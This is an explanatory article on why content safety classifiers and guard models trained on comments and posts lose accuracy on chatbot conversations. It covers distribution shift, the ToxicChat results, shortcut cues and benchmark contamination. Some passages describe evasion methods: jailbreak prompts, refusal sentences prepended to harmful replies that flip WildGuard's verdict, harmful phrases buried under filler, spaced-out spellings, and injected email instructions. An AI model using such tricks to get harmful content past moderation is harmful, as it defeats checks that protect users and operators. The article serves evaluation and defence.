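# Why content safety classifiers trained on raw text generalise poorly to conversations and new domains

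## What does a content safety classifier learn, and what does it assume about where it will be used?

A content safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels text as allowed or violating under a content policy, a service's rules for what it permits. Most also return a score for each category of harm, such as hate or self-harm. Publishers and social networks use them to screen comments and posts. Companies that run chatbots use them to screen users' messages and the AI system's replies. A classifier built on a language model for this purpose is called a guard model.

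Developers trained many content safety classifiers on isolated comments, posts or prompts, using one fixed list of harms. These classifiers lose accuracy in conversations and specialised products because of how developers build them.

The early tools came out of comment moderation. Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, takes a short text and returns a score for "toxicity". At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no migration help. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a web service that other programs can call, followed in 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and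 colleagues, 2022) explains how the company built the model behind it. Guard models arrived in December 2023 with Meta's Llama Guard, a language model that screens both prompts and replies and takes its list of categories as part of the input. From 2025 on, developers extended that idea with policy-conditioned classifiers, such as DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judge content by a written policy supplied with it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift on large platforms, where language models that can work from the platform's own rules are replacing static models that needed thousands of hand-labelled examples.

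### From a policy to a decision

Building a content safety classifier starts with a written policy. The policy's writers first list the categories of harm, called a taxonomy, and then decide what is allowed within each category. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two policies can have the same categories but differ in what they allow.

OpenAI's taxonomy had five top-level categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and the first three were graded by severity. Under hate, the most severe grade covered threats and calls for violence against a group, and the next covered derogatory stereotypes. A third grade, for allowed content, covered neutral mentions of a group's identity and hateful statements that a writer quotes to comment on them.

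Annotators then apply the rules to sample texts. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions made annotators rely on their own judgement, and that the model learned poorly from the resulting inconsistent labels. So OpenAI held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. Violations are so rare that an annotator who marked every text as allowed would agree with an auditor almost all the time. For each category, the auditors therefore graded annotators on ten texts that annotators had labelled as violating and ten to which the current model gave a probability of violation above 50%. To find remaining mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. A person then checked a sample of the texts where the model and the label disagreed.

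To build its classifier, OpenAI replaced the last layer of a small pretrained GPT model with eight small output networks, one for each of the five categories and one for each of the three most severe subcategories. Training adjusts the model's weights until labelled violations score high and allowed texts score low. If training goes well, the score approximates P(y|x), the probability that the label y is "violating" given the text x.

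A threshold turns the score into a decision. In *Moderation & Guardrailing*, Mistral AI's guide to its moderation service, a sample sentence about planning to take over the world scores 0.97 for dangerous and criminal content, which the service flags, and 0.013 for violence and threats, which it does not flag. Mistral set its thresholds where they performed best on an internal test set. It advises customers with a particular aim, such as fewer false alarms, to set their own thresholds on the raw scores.

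Older classifiers are not given the written policy when they classify text. They rely on whatever regularities linked the sample texts to the annotators' labels during training. For example, Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment for Perspective API as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme let annotators apply the label on either ground alone, so the model learned a broader definition than the one users read. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, call what a classifier learns in this way its implicit policy. This policy is fixed at training time and may not match that of the company that deploys the model.

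### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 messages, of which 50 break the policy.

| | Violating | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true violations that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are true violations, here 40 of 60, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of allowed texts that the classifier wrongly flags, here 20 of 950, or about 2%. The classifier's accuracy is 97%, but one that never flagged anything would get 95%, so researchers prefer F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product, divided by their sum). F1 is 0.73 for this classifier and zero for the one that flags nothing.

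All these figures are for one threshold. At a higher threshold, the classifier might flag only 25 messages, 20 of them correctly, which would raise precision to 80% and lower recall to 40%. At a lower one, it might flag 90 messages, 45 of them correctly, for 50% precision and 90% recall. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC. It measures how well the scores rank violations above allowed texts, without depending on a choice of threshold. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores roughly the share of violations in the data, which is 0.05 here. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore respectable on this traffic but no better than chance on a test set where half the texts are violations.

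Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores match the actual rate of violations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages score about 0.9, and 15 of those 20 are violations. The actual rate is 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts all texts into bins by score and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of texts. This bin holds only 2% of the messages, so it adds only 0.003 to the total. A classifier can therefore have a very low ECE on mostly harmless traffic and still be overconfident in the score range where it flags messages.

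### Raw text and conversation

Designers choose what the input x includes, and Mistral's service offers customers the two main options, raw text and conversations. Mistral AI's reference page, *Classifiers*, describes one endpoint that accepts a string or a list of strings. This is raw text, which the classifier judges with no record of who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. The other endpoint accepts a list of messages, each tagged with a role such as user or assistant. Mistral AI explains in its launch post, *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), that what counts as undesirable depends heavily on context, so it trained its model to classify the last message of a conversation in light of the rest.

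In a worked example from Mistral AI's *Explore and learn about Mistral's Moderation service*, a user asks a chatbot to reverse a string that looks like gibberish but spells "you should die" backwards. The program sends the whole exchange to the chat endpoint, which classifies the assistant's reply and flags it as violence. That reply would look bad even without the context. Context matters more for a message like "yes, do it tonight", whose meaning depends on the previous turn. Because the endpoint classifies only the last message, a service has to resubmit the conversation after each new message to check every turn.

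Perspective API scores a sentence or short text without information about the sender, the target or the rest of the thread, as most classifiers of its period did. It has no equivalent of the chat endpoint, so the same words get the same score wherever they appear.

### Three ways for use to differ from training

Nearly all machine learning assumes that a model will be used on texts from the same distribution as those it learned from. For safety classifiers, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes this as the assumption that future inputs will resemble those used to calibrate the model. Any violation of this assumption is called distribution shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) changes between training and use, and notes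 that the field's terminology is muddled. The types below have plain names, with the technical terms in brackets.

**Input shift** (covariate shift) means that the distribution of texts, P(x), changes while the way labels depend on the text, P(y|x), stays the same. A textbook chapter, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the model was not trained on anything like it.

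**Prevalence shift** (label shift) means that P(y), the share of texts that are violations, changes while P(x|y), the way violations and allowed texts look, stays the same. Recall and the false positive rate don't change under this kind of shift, because each is a rate within one class, but precision does. If only 5 of the 1,000 messages in the table were violations, the classifier would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 21 others, and precision would fall from 67% to 16%.

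The probability that an ambiguous text is a violation also depends on how common violations are, even when the rules stay the same. If a phrase is ten times as common in violations as in allowed texts, then by Bayes' rule a message containing it has a 34% probability of being a violation when 5% of traffic violates the rules, and just under 5% when 0.5% does. This is why, as González and colleagues observe, a classifier can't in general be well calibrated for two samples with different prevalence. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic, a mixture that Hartmann and colleagues say resembles no real corpus.

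**Policy shift** is a form of concept shift in which P(y|x) changes because the rules change. The textbook illustrates concept shift with soft drinks, which have different names in different parts of the United States. Mistral's tutorial contains an example from moderation, though perhaps not an intended one. A user asks for advice on investing in a tech startup. The tutorial lists the message as "safe", but the classifier flags it as "financial" because its categories include requests for tailored financial advice. That flag may be useful for a general chatbot, but an investment adviser's assistant is meant to answer such questions, so its owner would have to turn the category off.

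Policy shift is also the hardest of the three to notice. The textbook chapter points out that if every label flips while the inputs stay the same, the inputs alone can't reveal the change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) suggests that this kind of shift is also harder to correct, based on systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting by the true new proportions brought it back to 0.935, though the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. When the correct answers themselves changed, reweighting by the inputs could not correct for it. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision at a mild level of change, but roughly halved the share of requests answered. At twice that level, the recalibrated system answered none. These weren't moderation systems, so the figures don't carry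 over directly, but the contrast should, because it depends on which distribution changed and not on the subject of the texts.

All three usually occur together in a real deployment. As an example of input shift, Markov and colleagues found that the messages OpenAI's deployed products received were much longer than the texts in public datasets, which researchers had often collected from Wikipedia and Twitter, and that some were prompts containing several worked examples. Only 3.4% of randomly sampled production texts violated any category, whereas almost half of the prompts in the dataset for Llama Guard did, which gives some idea of how much prevalence can differ between a training set and live use. The public datasets also followed taxonomies that didn't match OpenAI's. The mixture keeps changing after launch. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe users who adopt coded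 language and pick new targets, and warn that a model can begin to miss more harmful content while the traffic as a whole looks much the same.

The three kinds of shift are also hard to tell apart when the classifier gets only raw text. For any given message, the classifier learns an average over the situations in which people posted it. The mix of situations is different in a chatbot than in a comment section, so the best label for the same message may change even if the policy doesn't. This looks like policy shift in the statistics, but it happens because the classifier's input leaves out the conversation.

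## How much do classifiers trained on comments and posts miss in chatbot traffic?

The first measurements predate today's chatbots. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook AI Research wanted to detect offensive messages in dialogue, but their labelled data came from the talk pages where Wikipedia editors argue about articles. They trained BERT, a small pretrained language model, on those comments, and it reached an F1 of 83.3 on held-out comments (F1 scores in this section are out of 100). F1 fell to 68.1 when they tested it on harmless small talk mixed with messages that crowdworkers had written to be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. In the first batch of messages, recall was 59%, compared with 82% on the Wikipedia comments.

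About one text in ten was offensive in both tests, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the drop. Adding crowd-written messages to the training data raised F1 to 88.0, but that score probably overstates how well the model detects offensive messages. The offensive messages came from crowdworkers and the harmless ones from a separate small-talk dataset, so a model could score well partly by telling the two sources apart.

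Dinan and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to try to get offensive messages past the Wikipedia model. The workers scored 4.56 points out of 5 on average. The average fell to 1.6 after two rounds of retraining on successful attacks. It rose to 2.89 when workers wrote replies in an ongoing conversation, even though the classifier had been retrained a third time. On those replies, a classifier that read the earlier turns had an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for one that read only the last message.

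All these messages were written to order, so they say little about what real users send to a chatbot.

### ToxicChat

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the first direct measurement on real traffic. It used a random sample of what people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. It kept only the first message of each conversation and excluded non-English messages and those shorter than three words. The final dataset has 10,166 messages.

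Four of the researchers labelled the messages, using a definition of offensive language from an earlier competition on social media posts. In a trial on 720 messages, they agreed 96% of the time and found 7.2% of the messages toxic. That agreement is good, but two people who each marked 7.2% of messages toxic at random would still agree on 87% of them. During the trial, the researchers noticed jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules, often in harmless-looking language. They treated these as a special case of toxicity and gave them an extra label.

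To save work, the researchers counted any message in the first stage of collection that scored below about 0.04 on Perspective API as non-toxic, without a human reading it. In the trial, this rule would have missed one toxic message in 48. People labelled 5,634 of the final messages, and the researchers used GPT-4 to look for toxic ones that the annotators had overlooked. Of the whole dataset, 7.1% was toxic, including the 1.75% that were jailbreaks.

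Lin and colleagues randomly split the data into training and test halves, and scored existing classifiers on the human-labelled part of the test half. At recommended settings, OpenAI's moderation endpoint had a recall of 11.7% and Perspective API 2.7%. Both were usually right when they flagged something, with precision of 84% and 91%. Perspective therefore caught roughly ten of more than 350 toxic messages, with about one false alarm.

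Two open models also performed poorly. ToxDectRoberta, trained on tweets, had the best F1 of the four classifiers, 34.6, but caught only 22% of toxic messages. HateBERT, which its developers had adapted to posts from banned Reddit communities, caught 77%, but only 6% of its flags were correct. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to a difference in domain, since people on social media state their views while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. One of their examples is a polite request to rank races by IQ, which contains no abusive words.

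OpenAI had also trained its model on production traffic, so its result doesn't cleanly show how a comment-trained classifier fails on chat. Much of the model's low recall came from the threshold. The *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* from LMSYS, the group behind the Vicuna demo, reports that the endpoint had a recall of 69.9% in January 2024 at a threshold of 0.02. Precision was 54.8% and F1 was 61.4, about three times the original 20.6. The card used an updated release of the dataset, and the endpoint may have changed too, so the threshold may not account for the whole gain. Still, the endpoint evidently gave many toxic messages slightly raised scores that were too low to trigger a flag.

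### One model, eight training sets

Commercial services differ in architecture, data and thresholds. To isolate the effect of the training data, Lin and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, separately on each of six existing datasets, on all six combined, and on the training half of ToxicChat. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds and tested every model on ToxicChat.

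| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech on Twitter | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen (statements generated by GPT-3) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentences from web pages) | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse aimed at chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
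| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

The model trained on Jigsaw comments missed four toxic messages in five, and its F1 was 44 points below that of the model trained on ToxicChat. Training on ConvAbuse closed about half of that gap. This is only weak evidence that conversational data transfers best, because the F1 for ConvAbuse had a standard deviation of 8 points between runs and was only 4 points above that of RealToxicityPrompts, which isn't conversational. The table does support the conclusions that ConvAbuse is better training data than Jigsaw comments and that even abuse aimed at chatbots is a poor substitute for the target traffic. People in ConvAbuse insult the chatbot, whereas many of the toxic messages in ToxicChat are requests for it to produce something.

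The model trained on all six datasets combined had an F1 of 42.7, lower than the models trained on either of the two best datasets alone. This is weaker evidence against training on varied data than it appears, because one of the six datasets was film reviews, and the model trained on those alone never made a correct flag. Including data like that would lower the score of any combined dataset. A fairer test would combine only datasets whose labels mean something close to "toxic".

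Lin and colleagues also tried giving the classifier the chatbot's reply. A model given only the reply scored 63.3, and one given both the message and the reply scored 72.6, which was no real improvement on the 72.1 for the message alone.

### How much of the gap comes from the text itself?

A classifier can lose accuracy on ToxicChat because the messages look different from comments (input shift) or because the annotators applied different rules (policy shift). The experiment changes both at once. The most obvious difference in rules concerns jailbreaks, which Wikipedia comment moderators didn't need a rule against and which make up about a quarter of ToxicChat's toxic messages. If all jailbreaks count as toxic, the published figures imply that recall without them would be about 12% for OpenAI, 3% for Perspective, 23% for the model trained on Jigsaw comments, and 64% for the one trained on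 ToxicChat. Jailbreaks therefore explain little of the gap, though the annotators' rules may have differed from Jigsaw's in other ways.

Rules for chat traffic differ on whether insulting the chatbot is a violation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model, gives the example of a user who swears at the chatbot and calls it garbage. The model correctly scores that message near zero, because its taxonomy covers harmful requests and the user isn't requesting anything. ToxicChat's definition of toxicity includes offensive language, so the same message is a violation under that definition. A classifier that interprets the message correctly can therefore still be marked wrong on one of the two tests.

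The models are also hard to compare because the eight training sets contained different shares of toxic text, and a model's strictness depends partly on that share. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), reports that doubling the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set made the guard model more permissive, and it reclassified borderline texts as safe. Some of the differences in F1 between RoBERTa models may therefore reflect how strict each model was rather than how well it had learned to recognise toxicity. This seems to apply to the ToxiGen model, which had high recall and very low precision.

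Filtering with Perspective probably favoured the older classifiers. Any toxic message that Perspective scored near zero was labelled "non-toxic" and left out of the evaluation, and a comment-trained classifier is likely to miss those messages. Judging by the trial, they made up perhaps 2% of toxic messages, so Perspective's true recall would be only slightly lower than 2.7%. The filter also makes the precision figures less certain, because the evaluation left out thousands of presumably harmless messages that a classifier might have flagged by mistake.

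The in-domain score of 72.1, however, is probably too high. The training and test halves came from the same two weeks of the same demo, and users of such services copy prompts from one another. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, contains one jailbreak prompt 3,903 times, from 211 users, and another 2,337 times, from 531 users. If copies of a prompt were in both halves of ToxicChat, the model could have classified the test copies correctly because it had been trained on the same text. That would have helped most with jailbreaks, where its recall was 83.5%. A test on messages from a later month would have been stricter.

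More recent experiments help to separate the effect of chat from the effect of changing datasets. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained DeBERTa-base, another small language model, on AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, two datasets of prompts to AI systems. Without the explanation method that the paper introduces, these models scored 57.1 and 57.9 on ToxicChat. The same model trained on ToxicChat scored 76.6. So a model trained only on prompts to AI systems still loses about 19 points, whereas Lin and colleagues' model lost 44 when trained on Jigsaw comments. The two experiments used different models and different releases of ToxicChat, but a rough reading is that nearly half of the loss attributed to comments would occur with any outside dataset, and the rest plausibly comes from training on comments.

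Larger models narrow the gap but don't close it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports the same kind of test on LR-Guard, which is built on a language model with 8 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as DeBERTa-base. LR-Guard scored 70.4 on ToxicChat after training on AEGIS2.0, 69.3 after training on WildGuardMix and 83.7 after training on ToxicChat itself. The version trained on ToxicChat also did worse on the other two datasets than the versions trained on them. It scored 79.4 on AEGIS2.0, compared with 88.0, and 73.8 on WildGuardMix, compared with 88.9.

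### Two classifiers on the same conversations

ToxicChat covers two weeks of traffic from one chatbot demo, whose users may have been unusually keen to test its limits. Larger collections of conversations lack human labels, so researchers can at best run several classifiers on them and check whether the results agree.

For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared through public links. They ran two classifiers on the messages: OpenAI's endpoint and Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw comments. For Detoxify, they used a low threshold of 0.1 and left out languages it doesn't support.

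| | Detoxify | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| User messages flagged | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot replies flagged | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Detoxify flagged more of the user messages, while OpenAI's classifier flagged twice as many of the replies. If the two ranked texts in the same order and differed only in their thresholds, one would flag more of both, so they must respond to different things. Yan and colleagues suggest that Detoxify is better calibrated to the way users write and OpenAI's classifier to the way assistants write. The replies do look less like comments, averaging 1,115 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 135 for user messages. But the pattern could also come from differences in what the classifiers are meant to flag. Detoxify was trained to detect rudeness, insults and threats, and chatbots are seldom rude. OpenAI's categories include sexual and violent content, which a chatbot may write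 on request without being rude.

*WildChat* measured how often two classifiers flagged the same messages, which the rates above don't show. It used the same pair of classifiers and the same threshold for Detoxify. Detoxify flagged 8.1% of user messages, OpenAI flagged 6.1%, and both flagged 3.7%. Both therefore flagged just over a third of the messages that at least one of them flagged. The researchers read examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic.

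Disagreement of this kind limits each classifier's recall. If every flag were correct, OpenAI's endpoint would have caught 58% of the toxic messages that the two found between them, and Detoxify 78%. Counting toxic messages that both missed would lower these figures, and ToxicChat suggests there could be many. Some of the flags must also have been wrong, and removing those could raise the figures. The overlap can't replace human labels, but it shows that a company relying on either classifier alone would miss much of what the other finds.

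### Current guard models on ToxicChat

OpenAI still publishes little evidence of how well its moderation endpoint works on chat. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the current endpoint as trained and tested on production and public data. The outside evaluation datasets it names contain tweets, posts from a white supremacist forum, Reddit comments and Jigsaw comments. ToxicChat has become a standard test for guard models, so many recent scores are available. The scores below come from Qwen, Islam and colleagues, and LMSYS.

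| Guard model | Known training on ToxicChat | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | None | 51.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | None | 53.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode | None | 68.9 |
| LR-Guard (8B), trained on AEGIS2.0 | None | 70.4 |
| WildGuard (7B) | None | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | None | 72.9 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | Part of its training data | 74.8 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | None | 75.6 |
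| ToxicChat-T5-Large (0.8B) | Yes | 82.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose mode | None | 82.8 |
| LR-Guard (8B), trained on ToxicChat | Yes | 83.7 |

Test releases and settings may differ between papers, so gaps of a few points mean little. "None" in the table means only that the developers or the papers reporting these scores don't name ToxicChat as training data. Islam and Surdeanu point out that GuardReasoner's training set drew on ToxicChat, AEGIS and WildGuardMix, so its score on any of the three is not a test on unfamiliar traffic, though it can be mistaken for one.

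Most guard models not trained on ToxicChat now reach an F1 of around 70 on it, far above the 5 to 35 of the classifiers that Lin and colleagues tested in 2023. ToxicChat-T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model fine-tuned on about 5,000 ToxicChat messages, still beats most of them. Its F1 is 31 points higher than that of Llama Guard 4, which is about fifteen times its size.

Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its two scores on each test come from the same model and the same messages, and differ only in whether controversial texts count as violations (strict mode) or not (loose mode). Switching from strict to loose raised F1 by 14 points on ToxicChat but lowered it by 15, from 91.4 to 76.0, on Aegis, an earlier version of AEGIS2.0.

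Qwen3Guard's F1 on ToxicChat rises when it lets through the messages it found controversial, which can only happen if few of them were violations. The arithmetic here implies that ToxicChat's annotators judged at most about a third of them toxic. The classifiers of 2023 mostly failed on this traffic by missing toxic messages, whereas a large part of Qwen3Guard's error in strict mode comes from flagging messages that the annotators allowed.

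## Which cues learned from public text fail on new text?

During training, a classifier learns to rely on any feature that helps it predict the label, even one that has nothing to do with harm. If most of the hateful examples are tweets, the "#" sign helps it predict the label, but not in text where "#" has other uses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere.

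One of their examples is a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. An ordinary test can't expose this shortcut because researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so both contain scans from the same hospitals. Collecting more data from the same sources doesn't help either.

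The alternative is to test on a different dataset, but as with ToxicChat, a low score there could come from different labelling rules rather than a shortcut.

### Early evidence from hate speech

Hate speech researchers faced this ambiguity years before guard models existed. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed experiments in which researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, fell by 30 points or more for older neural networks and, depending on the pair of datasets, by 2 to 30 points for BERT models.

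Some of that variation looks like shortcut learning. Models did well on each other's data when the creators of both datasets had used similar search terms to find posts, which suggests that the models had partly learned those terms. But the labels also differed. Fortuna and colleagues (2020), whose work the review covers, compared the average word content of each category and found that "hate speech" in one dataset was very different from "hate speech" in another.

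A model can do much worse on a new dataset even when the subject is the same. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023), a model had an F1 of 87% on the sexism dataset it was trained on and 52% on another sexism dataset. Models trained on all the datasets combined did best overall, but their training data included examples from the same source as every test set, so this result doesn't show how well they would handle data from a new source.

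### What OpenAI found in its own classifier

To look for shortcuts, Markov and colleagues took texts from the training set and removed tokens one at a time, each time choosing the token whose removal lowered the classifier's violation score least. They stopped when the score fell below 0.8. The average text shrank from 722.3 characters to 15.9, or about three words, so about 2% of the text was enough to produce a high violation score.

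One of the surviving fragments was "all immigrants", which the classifier could flag as hate even when the phrase appeared alone. The phrase occurred in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful. One of the safe examples warned that people who threaten to kill immigrants will go to jail. In the hateful examples, other words expressed the hate, and some of those were misspelled in ways that can get past filters. The shared phrase was an easier cue to learn than a set of rare misspellings.

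Such accidents seemed uncommon. The team checked the surviving tokens against other companies' moderation services and keyword lists, and inferred that about 97% were truly unsafe. This rules out most meaningless cues, but it's a weak test of whether the classifier uses context. A keyword list counts "kill" as unsafe both in a threat and in a question about closing a program, and the other services may have done the same.

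Markov and colleagues reviewed the remaining 3% by hand and found three faults. Irrelevant symbols such as full stops contributed to the score. Some fragments were nearly as long as the original text, a sign that the classifier had memorised it. The classifier also handled disguised spellings badly. When a writer had put spaces between the letters of an offensive word, only the last two letters remained after the reduction.

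Before each release, OpenAI staff also tried to make the model fail, a practice called red-teaming. They found that the "#" sign raised hate scores, probably because many hateful examples came from academic datasets of short tweets. In chatbot traffic, it marks headings and code comments. The word "black" raised scores for hate and violence even in a sentence about hating black cats. OpenAI added template sentences that applied the same insult to groups of people and to objects, so that neither the insult nor the identity word was enough to predict the label. This reduced the bias, but "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" the sexual content score.

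### Do current guard models have the same fault?

Guard models start from much larger language models, which can in principle tell a threat from a technical question. Whether they do depends heavily on the training data. Islam and Surdeanu tested their small classifier on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless prompts when trained on AEGIS2.0, and 5.6% when trained on WildGuardMix instead.

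The classifier also marks the words behind each verdict, and Islam and Surdeanu masked the three it marked most confidently as unsafe. F1 fell from 86.5 to 40.4 for the version trained and tested on AEGIS2.0, but only from 87.1 to 77.0 for the WildGuardMix version. These drops alone don't prove a fault, because masking a word can also remove the harm, and longer prompts have more words left after masking. But they fit the XSTest result, in which the AEGIS2.0 version reacted much more to single words than the WildGuardMix version did.

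The WildGuardMix dataset has a different shortcut, which affects the moderation of chatbot replies. Developers often collect safe replies from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful replies from models without safety training, so a classifier can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found 10,651 refusals among the dataset's replies to harmful prompts, all labelled unharmful. They then added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies without changing anything else. The most effective sentence made WildGuard, which was trained on this dataset, change its verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of the harmful replies, more than half of those it had originally caught. Three control sentences that weren't refusals together changed the verdict for only 0.7%.

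Two guard models trained on AEGIS2.0 data reversed their verdicts about 5% of the time, hardly more than with the control sentences. That dataset includes 5,200 safe replies added to make the wording more varied, some of which explain the danger or offer other help. The comparison suggests that the training data explains the low rate, but it isn't a controlled experiment because the models differ in other ways too.

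Feng and colleagues suppressed the shortcut without retraining by switching off a small share of each model's internal components. Across seven guard models, the average reversal rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Average F1 on unaltered replies barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0, so the ordinary test score had barely reflected the problem.

A guard model's accuracy can also depend on where the harmful words appear. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that many guard models' unsafe scores jump when a short alarming fragment appears. The jump can be correct, since one phrase can make a message harmful. But several of these models became much less accurate when the harmful phrase came early in a long prompt and harmless filler followed it.

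### Recognising the dataset

A classifier trained on several public datasets can also learn to tell the datasets apart, much as the pneumonia system learned to recognise hospitals. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied this with 18 public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Eleven contained only one of the two classes, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models and measured their AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

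The AUC for one language model was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Across four language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. In the two models Fomin examined more closely, 28% and 44% of the fifty most influential features lost at least half their weight or changed direction when a particular dataset was left out of training.

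Removing the 14 shortcut features identified in one model changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Fomin suggests that other features make up for their removal. The text labelled malicious also differs between datasets. Some contain openly harmful requests, while others contain instructions hidden in emails for an AI agent to read. Withholding a dataset can therefore remove most examples of one kind of attack as well as a set of superficial cues.

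### Published prompts and new ones

Public tests can also overstate a guard model's accuracy because of benchmark contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test prompts or close copies of them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model on the published prompts, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new ones.

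Accuracy is a poor measure here because, by Young's totals, about 38% of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard model that flags very little gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when they make up a smaller share of the set. The last two columns below estimate recall from the published totals, assuming each model was equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets.

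| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, published | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, almost entirely because the mix of prompts changed. That change doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy, and neither does the small sample, since Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at 8.2 points.

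Young suggests contamination as the cause of the drop but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove it. Many of the published prompts were jailbreaks collected in 2022 and 2023, so developers had time to train on them. A model could also have learned the style of published jailbreaks without having seen the exact texts, which would be a shortcut rather than contamination. Either would cause the same drop. A researcher could try to tell them apart by rewording the published prompts and checking whether detection gets worse.

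The new prompts were also harder. Young wrote them for the experiment in styles expected to get past guard models, and many put a harmful aim in a plausible professional or research setting. Some were so similar to ordinary workplace questions that a guard model might allow them under its own policy. Difficulty probably explains much of the drop. It may not explain all of it, because Llama Guard 3 caught about the same share of harmful prompts in the new set as in the published ones, but the new set had only 135 harmful prompts, so this is weak evidence at most.

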